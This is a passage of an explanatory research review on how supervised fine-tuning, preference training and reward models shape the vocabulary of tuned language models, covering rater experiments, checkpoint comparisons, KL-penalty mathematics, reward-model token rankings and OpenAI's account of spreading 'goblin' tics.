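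Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They excluded 11 who rated too few pairs, 158 who failed attention checks and 18 who answered too fast to have read the texts. The remaining 213 participants gave 4,039 ratings and chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4 per cent of the time (χ² = 9.4, p ≈ 0.002). Juzek and Ward concluded that participants "systematically and significantly prefer" texts with more of these words.

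The chi-square test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, but they cover only 30 pairs of abstracts, with about 135 ratings per pair. If one abstract in a pair happens to explain its study more clearly, most raters may choose it for that reason, whatever words it contains. A few such pairs can move the average by a couple of points.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between pairs and between participants. It estimated the average preference at 0.524, with z = 33.2 and p < 0.001. That z-value answers the wrong question, because it compares 0.524 with zero, and zero would mean that nobody ever chose the high-scoring abstract. Having no preference corresponds to 0.5. The standard error implied by the published figures is 0.524 / 33.2, or about 0.0158, so the relevant value is

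$$z = \frac{0.524 - 0.5}{0.0158} \approx 1.5.$$

The p-value is then about 0.13, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 49.3 to 55.5 per cent. The standard error can be checked from another published figure, the variance of 0.006 between pairs. Adding the ordinary sampling noise of 4,039 choices gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.006}{30} + \frac{0.25}{4039}} \approx 0.016,$$

which agrees. Juzek and Ward also report a variance of 0.104 between participants, which is too large to fit with the other numbers. If it is correct, the standard error should be larger and z would fall to about 0.9.

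The experiment's result is therefore in the predicted direction, but it does not show that raters generally prefer such words. The chi-square result applies only to these 30 pairs, and a preference can explain chatbot vocabulary only if it also appears in other pairs. The corrected result does not show that raters are indifferent either, because the interval includes preferences as strong as 55 per cent. The 4,039 ratings carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A repeat of the experiment would need about 110 pairs, with the same number of ratings per pair, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference of 52.4 per cent.

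Raters chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5 per cent of the time when it did not. The overall average implies that about 8 of the 30 pairs had the word. In the other 22, the preference is roughly 2.4 standard errors above 50 per cent. That would be significant if Juzek and Ward had planned the split, but they noticed it afterwards. Raters also seemed to dislike "nuanced", the word whose use increased most, which fits poorly with Juzek and Ward's explanation. They suggest that it had become conspicuous, as "delve" had. The scoring makes the problem worse because one use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average high-scoring abstract has in total, and that weight depends on a single occurrence in the base model's text.

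### Following one answer through the stages

Some developers publish checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the end of each training stage. Most of the evidence on when word choice changes during training comes from three sets of checkpoints: OLMo 3 7B, the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, and Tülu 3 8B, which starts from a Llama 3.1 base. Each set includes a base model and checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL). The three share much of their training recipe, so they are not independent tests.

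Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees named. When Parikh asked only for a word, with no category, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". Any word is a correct answer to that prompt, so topic and accuracy cannot explain the choice, although the task is very different from choosing between two terms in a paragraph.

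OLMo 3.1 32B started answering "serendipity" after SFT. The base model gave that answer in 0 of 199 attempts, so its true rate was probably below 1.5 per cent. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 27 of 198, or 14 per cent. Its share then fell to 7 per cent after DPO and 2 per cent after RL. The two smaller models never gave it in 50 attempts at any stage. Parikh found the word in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples for OLMo, but it was the most common word in examples that imitate a random-word tool, appearing 21 times. Those examples are a plausible source of the answer, but Parikh did not test this by retraining the model without them.

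Parikh measured how far each checkpoint's answers were from those of the other models across all 96 prompts. The measure is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is an answer's share of all the other models' answers, so a drop of one bit means the answers are twice as common among those models. OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after SFT, 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after RL. SFT also produced the largest change in the other two models, and Tülu moved slightly away from the common answers afterwards.

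Part of that step is only the model learning to answer at all. To separate this from a change of preference, Parikh skipped the sampling and compared the probabilities of the most popular answers, about six for each category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68 per cent both before and after SFT, but the preference grew stronger, with that answer's share of the candidates' total probability rising from 44 to 58 per cent. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) also studied the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints. According to Parikh, they too argue that SFT reveals and amplifies agreement already present in the base model.

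Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a larger role for the later stages. They gave the OLMo 3 7B checkpoints 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and counted the prompts for which one answer made up more than 65 per cent of the replies. The proportion rose from 17.8 per cent in the base model to 35.8 after SFT, 46.2 after DPO and 51.5 after RL. This is compatible with Parikh's result because Parikh's score falls when a model agrees with other models, while Vo and colleagues measured how often a model repeats itself. A model can become more repetitive without agreeing more with other models.

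Most of that growth depends on the wording of the prompt. Vo and colleagues also placed each question in 30 everyday situations. "Monarch" was still the answer in 93 per cent of the butterfly scenarios, but "42" fell from 73 per cent of replies to direct requests for a random number to 13 per cent of replies to the reworded ones. The share of prompts with a dominant answer that persists after rewording rose only from 9.8 per cent in the base model to 12.6 per cent in the final one, while the share with a dominant answer that does not persist rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. A study that tests a disputed term with a single prompt could therefore record a strong preference that disappears when the question is reworded.

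### Preferences that appear at DPO

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) compared the brand that a model names with the brand it recommends. Most models answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they most often choose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. Across 102 models, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 product categories.

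Parikh tested which training stage caused the shift by giving each checkpoint a short list containing both brands and measuring the probability of each after the words "I'd pick". SFT had little consistent effect. At DPO, the recommended brand gained 24 percentage points over the named brand in OLMo 3 7B, 11 in Tülu 3 8B and 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B, and all three 90 per cent intervals were above zero. Later RL changed little. The shift also appeared in choices other than brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave "pesto" a probability of 5 per cent as a base model, 27 per cent after SFT and 67 per cent after DPO.

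The preference data could hardly have taught these brands directly. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3 for recommendation requests in the 26 categories. The preferred answer named the brand in question three times, and the rejected answer once. DPO must have changed the recommendations through something more general in the pairs. In all three pipelines, other AI models had a large part in deciding which answers were better, and for Tülu the judge was GPT-4o. Where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tülu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice (interval 2 to 14). Parikh tested a later version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data, so the comparison is approximate. The result also limits what Juzek and Ward's experiments can explain, because a model can acquire a preference from an AI judge that no human rater shares.

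The timing depends partly on how it is measured. When Parikh sampled replies from OLMo 3 7B instead of reading probabilities, the recommended brand rose only from 34 to 36 per cent at DPO, then to 42 per cent at RL. In OLMo 3.1 32B, direct recommendations without a list had already shifted a good deal at SFT.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found another preference that arrives with DPO, but only in one version of the model. In the test, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The text stops just before the result, and Nguyen measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", which should be equal for a neutral predictor. Nguyen used 10 tasks of each kind and varied both their order and the side of the coin assigned to each. A bias toward the word "heads" would therefore cancel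 out, and any remaining difference has to come from the task assigned to the word.

In the Instruct version of OLMo 3.1 32B, which answers directly, the tilt towards the harmless task was close to zero in the base model and after SFT, then rose sharply at DPO. In the Think version of OLMo 3 32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the tilt stayed near the base model's level at every stage, including DPO. Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data. The Instruct pairs compare chat replies, so they reward good conduct in an assistant, while the Think pairs compare a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's, so they reward good reasoning.

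### Why the stages give different answers

| Measure | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serendipity" when asked for any word (Parikh) | OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers that match other models' most common one (Parikh) | OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| The same measure (Parikh) | Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Prompts with one dominant answer (Vo and colleagues) | OLMo 3 7B | 17.8% | 35.8% | 46.2% | 51.5% |
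| Recommended brand picked over the named one (Parikh) | Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | 69% | 68% |

The rows differ partly because the tasks differ. "Name a tree" calls for whatever comes up first, and the base model usually has a favourite already. SFT trains it to reply briefly with a single answer, which is enough to bring out that favourite. "Which one would you pick?" requires a judgement of quality. SFT examples contain good answers but no worse ones for comparison, whereas every DPO pair contains both. This plausibly explains why a model's judgements of quality change most at DPO, though it doesn't explain the large shift in direct recommendations at SFT in OLMo 3.1 32B.

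How much variety a model loses at each training stage depends at least as much on the data as on the stage itself. Karouzos and colleagues followed the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3 7B, which go through the same three stages with different data, and measured how much the meaning of 16 answers to the same prompt varied. Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety at SFT and only 4 per cent at DPO. Instruct had 38 per cent less variety than the base model after SFT and lost a further 23 per cent at DPO. The two versions are not fully comparable, because SFT for Instruct starts from the Think model after its own SFT, so the 38 per cent includes some recovery from an earlier loss. Still, neither version's results are enough to conclude that one stage is always responsible.

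It remains unclear whether Llama picked up "nuanced" and "underscore" from SFT examples, preference pairs, or both. The timetables above cover one-word answers and recommendations, which are too different from a word in the middle of a scientific sentence to settle the question. The direct test would be to repeat the abstract continuations on a model with public checkpoints, and Juzek and Ward mention OLMo as a strong candidate.

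### Style and variety depend on the recipe

Tuning makes some habits less common. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. The base model used 4 in 8,186 words and the tuned model none in 9,241. This result alone is weak evidence, because if both models used em dashes at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about one time in twenty. There is better evidence that tuned Llama models use few em dashes. Freeburg found none in about 40,000 words from two of them, where the base model's rate would predict about 20.

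Other companies' tuned models varied widely in the same test. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and GPT-5.4 used 1.4. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1. Freeburg concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the rate at some companies and lowered it at Meta. The variation suggests that the outcome depends on each company's training recipe. The effect of reinforcement learning itself is inferred, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models, and the tuned Llama had also been through SFT, which could have changed its rate.

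Tuned models also keep distinct vocabularies while giving similar answers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts. On their scale, 1 means answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more alike than answers picked at random from all the prompts. The score was 0.905 for overall meaning, but only 0.341 for shared word sequences, 0.115 for opening phrases and 0.101 for closing phrases. In OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, habits specific to each model appeared at SFT, and preference training then strengthened some differences and reduced others.

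Broader comparisons of style tend to find that base models write more like humans than tuned models do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of British texts in many genres. They compared the continuations with the real ones on a standard set of 67 features, such as pronouns and verb tenses, which linguists combine into six dimensions of style. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall, and davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well. Most models wrote denser, more informational prose than the humans did and spelled out references that a human writer would leave to context.

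The tuned models in that study received an extra instruction to continue in the same manner and style for at least five thousand words. Asking them to match the style should have narrowed the gap, but the length requirement may have changed the writing in other ways. Prompts can have large effects on style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT used at the time, its style was closer to that of newer GPT-4 models than to that of GPT-3.5 with a short prompt.

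Studies of variety reach different results partly because they count different things. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times headlines, then counted the grammatical types of words, such as verbs that need two objects, across the whole collection. Older base models used a wider range of types than the newspaper's journalists, and newer tuned models used a much narrower one. Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct word sequences across repeated answers to one prompt. They found that the variety of wording in OLMo 3 stayed level or rose with tuning, even as the answers became more alike in meaning. These findings are compatible, since a model could easily rephrase the same idea 16 times while relying on a small set of grammatical patterns. The models in the news study also differ in age, size and prompt,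 so tuning may not be responsible for the whole decline.

Most of the evidence on training stages comes from small, open models, whose habits can differ greatly from those of commercial products. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports how often a Mandarin construction similar to "not X, but Y" appeared in answers to 1,061 prompts. Commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, and human writers used it 0.94 times. The twelve open checkpoints included base, SFT and DPO versions, and ten of them used it less than 0.5 times, about half the human rate or less. Most of these checkpoints therefore do not show the overuse that researchers would want to explain.

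## How can a slight preference for a word become a large change in its use?

Some words become dozens of times more common after tuning, yet the raters in Juzek and Ward's experiment chose the abstracts richer in such words only 52.4 per cent of the time. Preference training can amplify a slight preference this much because a difference in reward multiplies the odds of a word, and the multiplier grows exponentially as developers weaken the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Training can also amplify preferences that no human judge holds, such as those that come from an error in a reward model or a quirk of an AI judge.

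### From reward to probability

RLHF balances a high reward against a penalty for moving away from the model that preference training started from. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of the answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the tuned model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

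The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The penalty weight $b$ controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. The probabilities must add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces that. Differentiating with respect to each $\pi(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

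$$r(y) - b\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $b$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to

$$\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \frac{r(y)}{b} + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b},$$

where $Z$ rescales the total to one. This rule, which also underlies the log-ratio measures described earlier, is older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through work on control theory in the 2000s.

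For any two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/b}.$$

The odds between the two answers change by a factor that is exponential in the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change, however weak the penalty.

The starting model $\pi_0$ is usually a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rather than the base model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, starts from the SFT model. The formula then covers only what preference training adds, and any word that SFT made common is already common in $\pi_0$.

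Papers also use the symbol $\beta$ in opposite ways. In the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, it is the penalty weight, written $b$ in the formulas above. In their 2026 paper on reward models, Christian and colleagues multiply the reward by $\beta$ and give the penalty a weight of $1/\beta$. Their formula for the implicit reward, however, follows the DPO convention. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 0.08, the odds rise by 123 per cent if $\beta$ is the penalty weight, but by only 0.8 per cent if it multiplies the reward.

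### A preference of 52 to 48

Suppose that judges compare two answers that are identical except that one contains "crucial" and the other "important", and that 52 judges in 100 choose "crucial". Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which

$$P(\text{judge prefers } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The difference in reward is therefore the logarithm of the judges' odds, $\log(52/48) \approx 0.08$. The table shows how the result depends on the penalty weight and on how often the starting model chose "crucial" over "important".

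| Penalty weight $b$ | Odds multiplied by | "Crucial" if it started at 50% | "Crucial" if it started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 83% | 55% |
| 0.01 | about 3,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

An evenly balanced model ends up with the judges' own split only when $b = 1$. Any smaller weight exaggerates the majority's choice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes weak penalties as common and gives 0.001 as an example of a weight that effectively leaves a single answer.

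Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective amplifies small preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes repetitive word choice in tuned models to the KL penalty, which uses a single weight for two terms, one favouring variety and the other favouring closeness to the starting model. With separate weights, a developer could preserve the judges' split of 52 to 48 and still let the model move far from its starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Without any penalty, the best strategy is to write the favoured word every time, even if judges prefer it by only 50.1 to 49.9. Both explanations concern the same equation, and both imply that a weak penalty lets small preferences dominate.

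The formula also gives the strength of preference needed to explain a known increase. In the smoothed estimate given earlier, the tuned Llama used "nuanced" about 57 times as often as its base model. If preference training alone caused that increase, judges would have had to favour the word by 60 to 40 at $b = 0.1$, or by 55 to 45 at $b = 0.05$. Neither preference is extreme, but Juzek and Ward's raters seemed, if anything, to dislike the word.

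The multiplier applies wherever the model could use the word, as long as each use adds the same amount to the reward. If judges notice only the first "crucial" in an answer, later uses add nothing to the reward.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The effect of $b$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $b$, and developers often rescale scores before training. The worked case also assumes that the reward model has learned the 52 to 48 preference accurately. Reward models make errors, and training amplifies errors just as it amplifies real preferences, so a large increase in a word's use is poor evidence that judges preferred it. If judges have no preference but the reward model scores "crucial" 0.2 too high, a penalty weight of 0.05 makes the odds of the word 55 times higher.

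Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and one set of parameters has to serve every prompt, so the model cannot match the ideal probabilities for all of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this problem for rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. When the penalty is weak and the ideal is out of reach, the easiest way to score well is to put almost all the probability on a few valid answers. Training can then remove much more variety than the formula implies. This prediction is qualitative, and the reverse can also happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are more varied than those they should match.

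Reinforcement learning can reward a word only if it appears in the answers that the model generates, and a word with a tiny starting probability may never appear. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined this with the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. The training rewarded correct solutions to mathematical problems, with no judge of style. The first 18 runs started from base models that hardly ever used the word. The median gain in accuracy was 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One of these models went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

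Base models that already used the word gave a different result. Reinforcement learning raised "wait" from 5.07 to 12.68 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in OLMo 3 7B, and from 4.95 to 6.62 in Xiaomi's MiMo. Most of the evidence therefore fits a process that multiplies existing habits. But in the one exceptional run, the base model had written "wait" once in 434,190 tokens and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000, more than a hundredfold increase, so even a very rare word can increase sharply. And when Kou and colleagues used a common algorithm with no KL penalty to train a base model that already used "wait", the word's frequency did not multiply. A weaker penalty raises only the words that appear in higher-scoring answers, and those depend on the training recipe.

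### The same result without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + b\log Z.$$

$Z$ is a sum over all possible answers, which makes it expensive even to estimate. It is the same for two answers to one prompt, however, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives

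$$P(\text{judge prefers } A) = \sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - b\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

DPO adjusts the language model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. It uses the implicit reward, $b\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, in place of the reward model's score.

Suppose the data contain 100 judgements of the same pair, 52 of them for "crucial". At the start, the model is identical to its frozen reference copy, so the difference in implicit reward is zero and the predicted preference for "crucial" is 50 per cent. Each judgement pushes the model towards the winner, in proportion to the predicted probability of the opposite judgement. At first, there are 52 pushes of 0.5 towards "crucial" and 48 pushes of 0.5 away from it, so the model becomes more likely to use the word. The pushes balance when the predicted preference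 reaches 52 per cent, because 52 × 0.48 equals 48 × 0.52. The difference in implicit reward is then 0.08, and with $b = 0.1$ the odds of "crucial" have risen 2.2 times, as in RLHF.

Real collections seldom contain 100 judgements of one pair, and many contain only one judgement per pair. If that judgement favours "crucial", the pair has no opposing judgement to limit the odds. The fit keeps improving as the odds grow, so they stop growing only when training ends or when judgements of similar pairs favour the alternative. Small, accidental patterns in the preferred answers can therefore have large effects under DPO as well.

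### What reward models score highly

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer and find which words earn high rewards. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were based on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 tokens to score for each Gemma-based model and about 128,000 for each Llama-based one. This search finds the highest-scoring token even if a chatbot would never write it.

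Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The Gemma-based one ranked "LOVE" first and "felicity" second, while the Llama-based one ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model also gave a high rank to "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. In a separate test that included phrases, the top-ranked entry was "Unconditional love" for five of the ten models and "Sports bra" for one.

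Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This association was statistically significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, in eight for the greatest and in seven for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could produce the pattern for the first two prompts. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the association was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The evidence for a general bonus for common words is therefore mixed, although positive meaning cannot explain all of the association.

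A bonus for common words would count their frequency twice, because they already have a high probability in the starting model. *Verbalized Sampling* works out the consequence. If the reward equals an answer's true quality plus $a$ times its log-probability in the starting model, the formula becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+a/b}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/b}.$$

An exponent above one makes likely answers even more likely, even when the alternatives are just as good. To test whether human raters favor likely answers, the study used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters scored the answers to which base models assigned higher probability as more helpful, with an estimated $a$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

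With $a = 0.57$ and $b = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7, so a word that the starting model chose 60 per cent of the time would be chosen 94 per cent of the time after tuning. Even if helpfulness ratings can stand in for rewards, this calculation applies only to one-word answers. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, so changing one word in a 100-token answer has only a hundredth of the effect, and the same word would rise from 60 to about 60.6 per cent. The calculation may partly explain why tuned models have such strong favourites in one-word tests, but it does little to explain why a particular word becomes common in long prose.

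The reward models gave some names for groups of people very low scores. In the Llama-based model above, "homosexuals" ranked second from last in the vocabulary, and in the Gemma-based one "blacks" was near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes. The scores might reflect the terms, which many writers now avoid, and not the groups, but a comparison with human rankings makes that explanation less convincing. On the website EloEverything, where 12,515 visitors had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 items. Its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st.

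A drop of more than 6,000 places is hard to dismiss, even though the visitors are not a representative sample and the reward models' rankings agreed only moderately with theirs overall. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of these groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety data, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to the names as well as the abuse. They did not test this explanation, or whether models trained on these rewards mention the groups less often.

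### Preferences inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with word preferences from that model's training. In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues used a list of 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency, the pursuit of individual goals, or communion, the forming of relationships. They asked the ten reward models 54 versions of the question about the greatest or worst thing ever. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. The difference was medium-sized. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

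The same split appeared in the probabilities of the underlying language models, including the versions that had only been pretrained, so preference training did not create it. It also does not seem to be limited to small models. The contrast described earlier between Llama's "Freedom" and Gemma's "Love" appeared in all 21 comparisons of tuned models of different sizes, and it generally grew with size.

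Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then levelled off without closing. Training on datasets of different sizes suggested that roughly 100,000 pairs or more are necessary to mitigate it. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text.

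The original model can affect the final vocabulary twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. If a chatbot and the reward model used to train it are both built on Llama, a preference for the word "freedom" can enter by both routes, even if no judge showed that preference.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of how a reward spread a word. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed several uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

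A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of the word, which makes mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which could explain some whimsy, but they did not mention goblins and could not explain why the word was spreading from one release to the next.

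OpenAI next used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This is nearly a direct observation of the first step in the argument, a difference in reward between answers to the same problem. But the figure is only a share of datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference or the penalty weight, so nobody outside the company can check whether the formula predicts the actual rise.

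Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. As mentions of the creatures became more common under those instructions, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it would not predict this spread. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others.

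The words could then spread through training data, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as SFT examples. If rewarded outputs use "goblin" more often, a model trained on them becomes more likely to use it too. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Because of this reuse, someone comparing checkpoints could attribute a word to SFT when the habit began with a reward given to an earlier model.

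OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing their names. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it used the names more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

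The link between the reward and the Nerdy goblins is well supported. The explanation for the creatures outside that personality is less certain, because OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether they still appeared. GPT-5.5 shows that the habit could outlast the personality, but either direct transfer between prompts or reused SFT data would produce that result.

### How an AI judge can impose vocabulary

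In constitutional training, an AI judge's interpretation of a principle replaces human choices. Suppose the principle is to choose the more respectful answer, and two answers are identical except that one says "addict" and the other "person with an addiction". People might prefer the longer term by 60 to 40, while a single model that interprets the principle the same way every time might choose it in 95 cases out of 100. With $b = 0.1$, training on the people's preference would multiply the odds of the longer term by 58. Training on the model's preference would multiply them by about six trillion, and "addict" would almost disappear. A developer could cap the judge's recorded confidence at 60 per cent, but training would still multiply the odds by 58.

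An AI's interpretation of a principle can affect its vocabulary even before the judging begins, because the model rewrites its own answers and later learns to imitate the rewrites, including any words it introduced.

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, tested whether models interpret subjective phrases as people expect. They assembled 210 phrases, 27 of them from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. For each phrase, they estimated what change inside a model would affect its output in the same way as adding the phrase to the prompt. If two phrases had similar changes, they had similar effects on the model's output. Human annotators then said whether they expected that editing a text to fit one phrase would also make it fit another better. The researchers looked for pairs of phrases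 that had similar effects on the model but that people considered unrelated or opposed.

To check these pairs, they had two small models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, answer 100 ethical questions and then edit the answers to fit a phrase as strongly as possible. GPT-4 compared each edited answer with one edited without a target phrase. When Mistral edited its answers to support the "value of freedom", a phrase from Claude's constitution, GPT-4 judged them more manipulative in 85 per cent of cases and more unethical in 63 per cent. When Llama edited its answers to be "humorous", GPT-4 judged them more demeaning in every case.

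As a baseline, pairs that the researchers picked without using the model's behaviour had average success rates of 44 to 51 per cent for Mistral, so 85 per cent is a clear effect and 63 per cent a modest one. GPT-4's judgements seem reasonable, since it agreed with human annotators 97 per cent of the time when the annotators were unanimous. The instruction to edit as strongly as possible probably exaggerated the side effects, and neither model is one of Anthropic's. Even so, the results show that an abstract value can lead a model to change a text in ways that people reading the same principle would not expect. A judge model that interpreted the value the same way could reward the wording that came with those changes.

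Jones and colleagues did not train a model on the edited answers or count the words in them, so their study does not isolate the effect of constitutional training on vocabulary. The comparisons of OLMo and Tülu checkpoints do not isolate it either, because they do not separate the effect of written principles from the judge's habits. A direct test would train several copies of one SFT model on the same prompts with the same AI judge, and change only the principle. If "addict" became rare only when the principle mentioned respect, the likely cause would be how the judge interpreted the word.

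## Do tuned models favour politically or socially approved terms?

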